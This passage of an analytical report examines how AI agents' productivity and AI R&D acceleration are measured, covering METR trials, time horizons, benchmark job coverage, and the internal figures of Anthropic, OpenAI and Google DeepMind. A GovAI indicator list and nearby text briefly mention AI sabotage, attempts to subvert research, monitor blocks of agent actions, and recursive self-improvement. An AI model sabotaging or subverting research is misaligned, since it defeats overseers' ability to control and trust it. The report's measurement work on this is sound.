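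METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because the developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

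For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three of them take two hours each and the rest take nine, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI helps with most, the saving measured in the trial is only 10%.

The follow-up had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people whose time was worth more. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

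METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one, and the selection of tasks supports that, but it's harder to say how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the full account supports. In the full account, METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change and bases its belief in a speed-up partly on conversations with participants.

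Saving time also doesn't always mean producing more value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the 2025 trial is another reason to doubt both numbers. Still, the gap between them suggests that even an accurate measure of speed would overstate usefulness.

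### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The maintainers and developers in these studies all write software. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the work in the wider economy agent benchmarks represent. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them. They used GPT-5 to match each sampled task to job families and skills in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

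The benchmarks concentrate on computer and mathematical jobs, which the researchers put at 7.6% of US employment. The true share may be lower, since *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives 5.2 million workers in these jobs, which is closer to 3% of all US workers. The summary lists 8,622 benchmark examples for these jobs, or about 1,660 per million workers. It lists 3,186 for the 18.2 million people in office and administrative support, or about 175 per million.

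Benchmarks also neglect some fields where most work is digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the work in management and 70% in law is digital, yet these fields account for 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Managers earn about $1.3 trillion a year in total, more than either of the groups above. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe and check. There is no pass-or-fail test for a manager's decision to cancel a project, for example.

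Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of O*NET's job categories and 85.4% of its general skills, which correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. SWE-bench alone covers 13.0% and 17.1%, which correspond to three families and seven skills. Coverage is a low bar, because one matching example is enough for a job category or skill to count as covered. Getting information and working with computers dominate the examples, while dealing with other people is largely missing.

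Coding benchmarks have poor content validity for predicting how agents will affect work in general, because they test only software tasks. Better grading or secret tasks would not improve this. Software skills may carry over to other jobs that involve computers, and a benchmark used only to measure coding doesn't need to cover fields such as law.

### Tasks from real employees

GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covers 47.8% of the job categories, more than any other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But even a broad benchmark consists of tasks that someone wrote or adapted for a test. A company can instead record what happens when its employees hand real work to agents.

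OpenAI did this for AI research and published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, in which an agent monitors a model during training. They failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

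The spread is more informative than the average, because a manager who knew only the 46% would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with that code. The tasks are also closer to paid work than those in any benchmark, because an employee wanted the result. But they come from one company that makes the agents, and AI research is again mostly computing, so they don't fill the gap that Wang and colleagues found.

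### How METR measures a time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 46% on one set can't be compared with 46% on another. METR tries to solve this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times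 from its quality checks.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, looks for shortcuts and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1/4, as the tasks get 16 times longer. The odds halve each time the length doubles, so k = 1. They are 2 at one hour and 1 at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon on the same curve is only half an hour, and that number is more relevant to a reader who needs a reliable agent. METR's actual fit uses results from over a hundred tasks, which never fall exactly on the curve.

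A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. A maintainer might need 20 minutes for a change that takes a newcomer two hours, most of it spent finding the right file. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

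*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how errors in the human times affect the results. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

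A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time was close to linear, so this affects comparisons among older, weaker models more than comparisons among recent ones.

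### When the tasks run out

METR can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails enough tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it noted that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026). In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

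In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. "At least" reflects this limit and doesn't guarantee a minimum, since the interval extends well below 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview, so the two estimates alone can't show how much better the newer model is.

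The curve has to be extended past the data, which makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and an agent passes 80% of them. It reaches 50% at 64 hours if its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, at 32 hours if they fall to a quarter, and at about 256 hours if they fall by only 30%. All three curves agree at 16 hours, and the choice between them depends on a few results on long tasks. This is another case of saturation, but on METR's scale the estimates spread out instead of bunching together, and become almost meaningless.

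Longer tasks would help, but they're expensive because a person has to do each one first. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist labour, and more if some attempts failed.

METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

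In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings avoid the problem of automatic grading, but they depend on a few people's opinions of what is useful and are hard to convert into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

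### Where the designs agree and clash

The same patches yield very different time horizons depending on whether automatic tests or maintainers judge them. METR applied its time-horizon method to the patches in the maintainer study, using the human time estimates that came with SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
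| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The maintainers' column exaggerates the difference. Maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, so a merge rate of one half is a demanding standard. The benchmark also has few very short or very long tasks, so the shortest horizons are extrapolations. But the order of the models also changes when maintainers judge the patches. GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' reviews because its code quality was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both measures. Five models are too few to show how often a higher score means better work, but they do show that a lead on the tests can disappear when people review the code.

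OpenAI's data also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can finish alone. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete about half of METR's tasks of a little over two hours. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in real research. Agents' performance in the workplace therefore seems to lag their benchmark performance by more than a year. The true lag may be shorter, because METR's times come from newcomers. If OpenAI's times are for people who know the company's code, its two-hour tasks would take METR's contractors longer.

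*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap. For the same models at 80% success, Naam puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times the ones inside OpenAI and 41 times the ones inside Google. For the benchmark horizons, Naam used an extrapolation from a capability index rather than METR measurements. The index gives each model a single number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. For the best model of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, implying that the latter is about 12 minutes.

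The 12 minutes and the 46% can both be right if success on real tasks falls slowly with length, because an agent can then complete nearly half of the long tasks and still fail a fifth of the short ones. Some short tasks may fail because the request was unclear or the agent lacked access to a file. Naam's own list of objections includes impossible tasks. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%, and its 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability. The 33-fold gap is therefore weak evidence of how much benchmarks overstate skill, but it is a good reason not to expect reliable work from an agent with a long horizon.

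The results from these designs differ more on progress. The time horizon's doubling time changes little under different assumptions about how long tasks take humans, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. That comparison covers one company over four months. Over a longer period, work outside the benchmarks has also improved. METR's original developers took 19% longer with AI, while those who returned for the follow-up took 18% less time, even though the follow-up probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

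Epoch AI found similar growth in 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of its Codex agent between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change. On a small but growing share of days when someone contributed, the output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This is evidence about work that people kept, which benchmarks can't provide. But people guided the agents, the time estimates come from AI models, and the data exclude failed attempts.

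These results support treating a large rise in scores over a year as evidence that agents have become more useful, but not as a measure of how much more useful. They give much less support for using scores to choose between two current models, because the maintainers' preferences among models released within months of each other differed from the test results. A company making that choice would learn more by having its own developers review a few dozen patches from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.

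## What developers measure inside their own companies

An AI developer can watch its own staff use a new model on real work, often months before anyone else gets it. It has reason to measure that work instead of relying on public benchmarks, because many of them are saturated and none shows how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. That speedup also matters outside the company, because progress could become much faster if AI helps to build better AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

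### Six measures from Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives six main measures of how much of the company's research and engineering its model Claude has taken over.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Software that traces who wrote each line |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Nobody, since it is a count |
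| Output with AI compared with output without it | Median of 4 times | 130 research staff, judging themselves |
| Success in open-ended coding sessions | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Claude |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 52 times, up from 3 | A timer and correctness tests |
| Next steps better than a researcher's | 64%, up from 51% | Claude, knowing how the session ended |

The 80% figure covers only lines that reached Anthropic's production code. The company considers it conservative because its software misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining 20% includes files that no person wrote. Its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also counts scripts and experiments. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do or how long people spent checking it.

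If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and 80% of it can be traced to Claude, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they used to (one employee had written no code for about five months), so much of that 20% is probably generated files or Claude's untraced work.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), Anthropic later stated in a securities filing that each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Useful output is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, so either engineers now merge a different kind of code or the two documents count differently.

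In a March poll, Anthropic asked staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have had anyway. The answers are staff's own estimates, which can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than a factor of four. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk.

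For the session measure, a Claude model reads each Claude Code session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one open-ended session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. The model judging the sessions may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and a session can count as a success even though someone finds a bug the following week. People also learn which requests an agent handles well, so part of the rise in success may come from better requests.

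The optimisation task relies least on opinion. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. If the original program took an hour, Claude Opus 4's version (May 2025) would take about 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's (April 2026) about 70 seconds. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to get it down to 15 minutes. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The task also gives Claude its goal and its measure of success, which a researcher often has to choose.

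Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points.

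Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64% win rate doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with both win rates would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions were like those in the first set. The rise in win rate from one model to the next is more informative than any single win rate, because every model faced the same moments.

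Anthropic also describes a complete research project from April on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

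### An index of automated research

In September, Anthropic tried to measure the automation of all its AI research on one scale. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index, along with measures of how people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. The index's levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates how far AI has automated each.

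| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | None |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
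| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI contribution. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work autonomously, and more than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above.

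Claude therefore gathered the evidence and gave the ratings on a question about Claude. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective", and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directs the work, a detail that messages and documents may not record. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If much of the work was already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement would have moved a large share of it into level 4.

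The sample probably also misses some work, such as decisions that two people make in conversation, which leave less of a record than a week of debugging. Anthropic says these decisions are the part of research that Claude does worst.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI count

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

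Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic has automated about twice as much. Google counted code changes, while Anthropic counted research work of all kinds. Their definitions also differ. At level 4 of Anthropic's index, a person still supervises and corrects the work, which Google might well count as steering. If so, all of the work in the index would count as needing a person, because none of it reached level 5.

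The capability index is more useful for judging progress because it measures the models that research produces rather than the research activity. A steady rise in the index is evidence against a large acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, AI may be supplying the extra effort needed to keep the same pace.

In a late November interview, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim is compatible with a person steering most code changes, but harder to reconcile with the October measurement, which found no significant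 speed-up. AI may have let the company release models more often without making capability rise faster, or its effect may have grown since October.

OpenAI mostly reports how much its researchers use agents. It found that median token use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. For every workday of human labour, the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort.

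The last figure measures agent running time, not research output. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents run for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day, added up across agents that often work at the same time. Eight hours spent on a dead end still count as a full workday. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

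Some of OpenAI's other measures track results more directly. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power to run them. Between January and July, agents' success rate rose on tasks whose outcome an automated classifier could determine, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. This evidence is modest, but it doesn't depend on a model's assessment of its own work.

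High-level planning still makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This small share may understate the agents' influence, since an agent can suggest an experiment in one sentence and then need thousands of lines to carry it out. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Why eight times the code need not mean eight times the progress

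Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding s times faster and every project needs the same mix of work as before, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s).

If coding is half of the work and becomes 8 times faster, output rises by a factor of 1.78. Even if coding took no time, output would only double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already reached one such limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

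But in this example the amount of code can at most double too, because the number of projects at most doubles and each project still needs the same amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either they found worthwhile uses for more code per project, or much of the extra code does little for research.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the first possibility implies, though some colleagues there reject the argument. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one, and that AI speeds up only coding. The result then depends on how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, more of one kind of work is of little use without more of the other, and when it is high, one can largely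 replace the other.

Let a be the speed-up of coding per hour, M the growth in code and R the growth in the researcher's total output. If coding took half the time before AI, then

R = (0.5a^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = a^σ / R^(σ−1).

At σ = 1 the formula for R reduces to √a, and M equals a. Setting M to 8 gives the following results.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Growth in total output |
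|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become enormously faster to explain the growth in code, and people have most of their time free for other work. If code is a good substitute, people now spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same growth. Kwa concludes that Anthropic's researchers probably get more than twice as much done, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

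The weakest assumption is that a new line is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the gain to 2.1 at σ = 1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. Those two adjustments would leave 2.7 times as much useful code, for a gain of 1.6.

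Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level within two quarters, while newer models didn't become much wordier. This is a good answer about verbosity, but it is weaker on the code's value, because people write more code they wouldn't have bothered with before as it gets easier to produce. One reader of Kwa's argument also suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research.

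Someone with access to the code could settle part of this with little work. Another reader proposed having AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the programs do. Comparing how much each sample shrinks would show how much of the growth is padding.

The three cases in the table also agree closely only for multiples near eight. At 45 times the code, the number in Anthropic's filing, they give gains of 3.7, 6.7 and 12 times, so the larger count provides less information about research than the smaller one.

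### What a fourfold gain would imply

In the document it released with Mythos Preview, two months before the June disclosures, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company hadn't defined productivity, and distinguished several meanings. A fourfold serial gain means that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold parallel gain means that AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is less useful. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

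This third measure can be very large even when there has been little progress. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have been done, so the fixes can't have been worth four years of an engineer's time to the company. A reply on Redwood Research's blog similarly criticizes measures of the share of work AI does for ignoring how AI changes which work a company takes on. The objection also applies to Anthropic's September index.

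To get from researchers' speed to AI progress, Redwood allows for the computing power that experiments need, which doesn't grow just because people work faster. It estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs. If L is the serial gain, progress speeds up by a factor of

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. In April, Redwood guessed that the gain was about 1.55-fold, which would make progress 1.2 times as fast. Redwood considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which for a fourfold gain means progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

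The dispute affects safety decisions because Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold in assessing the risk from automated research. The company wrote that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if it observed a fourfold gain. By Redwood's formula, a 5.3-fold serial gain is enough to double the pace, and a 40-fold gain would make progress more than five times as fast. So either the fourfold figure didn't measure a serial gain, or Anthropic was much closer to its threshold than it said.

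Anthropic answers part of the criticism in its June account. It says the question concerned projects people would have had anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes, and concedes that the median is probably too high. It doesn't give a serial gain or explain the factor of ten. Redwood suggests having an outside group survey employees who understand the definitions. This would address the vagueness but not people's tendency to overrate AI's help.

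Under Redwood's formula, Kwa's gain of 2.8 makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The three gains for the 45-fold count give speedups of 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0, if all that code is worth having. METR's own estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The overlap is mildly reassuring, but the formulas have enough uncertain inputs to fit almost any result in that range.

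Anthropic also argues that a shortage of human judgement needn't hold progress back much. It says most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's disclosures don't separate Claude's contribution to better models from the effects of more computing power, more data and research led by people. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't test the argument against Anthropic's own results.

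### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed 14 more informative measures in March, before most of these disclosures. The table lists them alongside the nearest figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published, mainly in their reports on research automation.

| Indicator | Nearest published figure |
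|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Anthropic's optimisation task |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Partly: Anthropic compares people with AI |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches in tests | None |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | All three, in documents released with models |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | None |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic and OpenAI |
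| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | None |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Partly: Anthropic's review of past bugs |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partly: Anthropic's blocked actions |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | None |
| How the company divides its computing power | Anthropic, and partly OpenAI |
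| Computing as a share of research spending | Partly: OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs |
| Actions AI may take without approval | None |

Companies and journalists most often quote the share of code that AI writes and the amount of code per engineer, but neither is on the list. Google DeepMind's October figures don't closely match any of the 14, though its capability index, like the fall in computing power, measures how fast AI is improving.

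Several of Anthropic's figures only loosely match the measures Chan and colleagues want. Anthropic reports that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions its agents took in August, but those blocks can include mistakes as well as attempts at subversion. The company also estimates that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Chan and colleagues instead want the rate of defects in AI's work at each level of human oversight, which would show whether lighter checking lets more errors through.

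They stress that the indicators are most useful together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, a company should worry more than it would about either change alone. Measures of computing power are also most useful together. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing in one week of July went to safety research, and calls the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. In August, security concerns led OpenAI to restrict where staff could run its Astra model, and the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the figure for that class alone would have greatly overstated the slowdown.

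Data on how researchers spend their time would do the most to clarify the argument about code. The three cases in Kwa's model have the same gain at eight times the code, but they differ in how much of a researcher's time coding now takes and in what happens next. If coding takes about 17% of that time, other work is already the bottleneck, and a researcher's output could rise to no more than four times the old level even if coding took no time. If it takes about 83%, there is no such ceiling. OpenAI's November report includes a section on how its researchers spend their time, and Anthropic could add the same measure to its count of merged lines.

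## An outside evaluator's check of internal data

Outsiders can seldom check a developer's figures on its own research, but in August 2026 METR got the chance to do so inside Anthropic. For eleven weeks, its staff studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results. Much of the evidence METR could publish comes from a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

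### How a capability index works

Epoch AI designed its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that have taken different tests. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

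where s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Nobody observes C, D or s directly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores.

Suppose that s = 1, that model X has an ability of 1 and that model Y has an ability of 3. They would get these scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one:

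| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| X (C = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Y (C = 3) | 95% | 73% |

If X is tested only on the easy benchmark and Y only on the hard one, both score 73%. If other models have been tested on both, their results show that the hard benchmark is two units harder, so the index places Y two units above X. An index can therefore cover hundreds of models even though few have been tested on every benchmark.

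Saturated benchmarks contribute little to an index, so it needs some tests that the best models still fail. On a very easy benchmark with a difficulty of −3, X would score 98.2% and Y 99.8%, and a few faulty tasks could hide that difference.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving s. A gain of 20 points is therefore meaningful only when compared with other models' gains on the same index.

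### Anthropic's own version

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model documentation, the company applies the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR calls this version AECI. Anthropic combines its internal results with Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two sets, and an error in those results would shift every score that depends on them. So an AECI score of 160 and an Epoch score of 160 don't represent the same ability.

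The two indexes also use different tests to measure ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks. That would raise their AECI scores above what Epoch AI would measure, even if Anthropic trained no model on the test tasks themselves.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with two straight pieces to its scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Stretching the scale changes both slopes by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of unit. But it can still mislead if a point represents a larger gain in capability on one part of the scale than on another. *General capability*, a critique of such measures, compares them to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence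 as the step from 85 to 100. If a company's best model gained 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, its progress doubled only if the later points represented as much gain in capability as the earlier ones.

### What Anthropic let METR see

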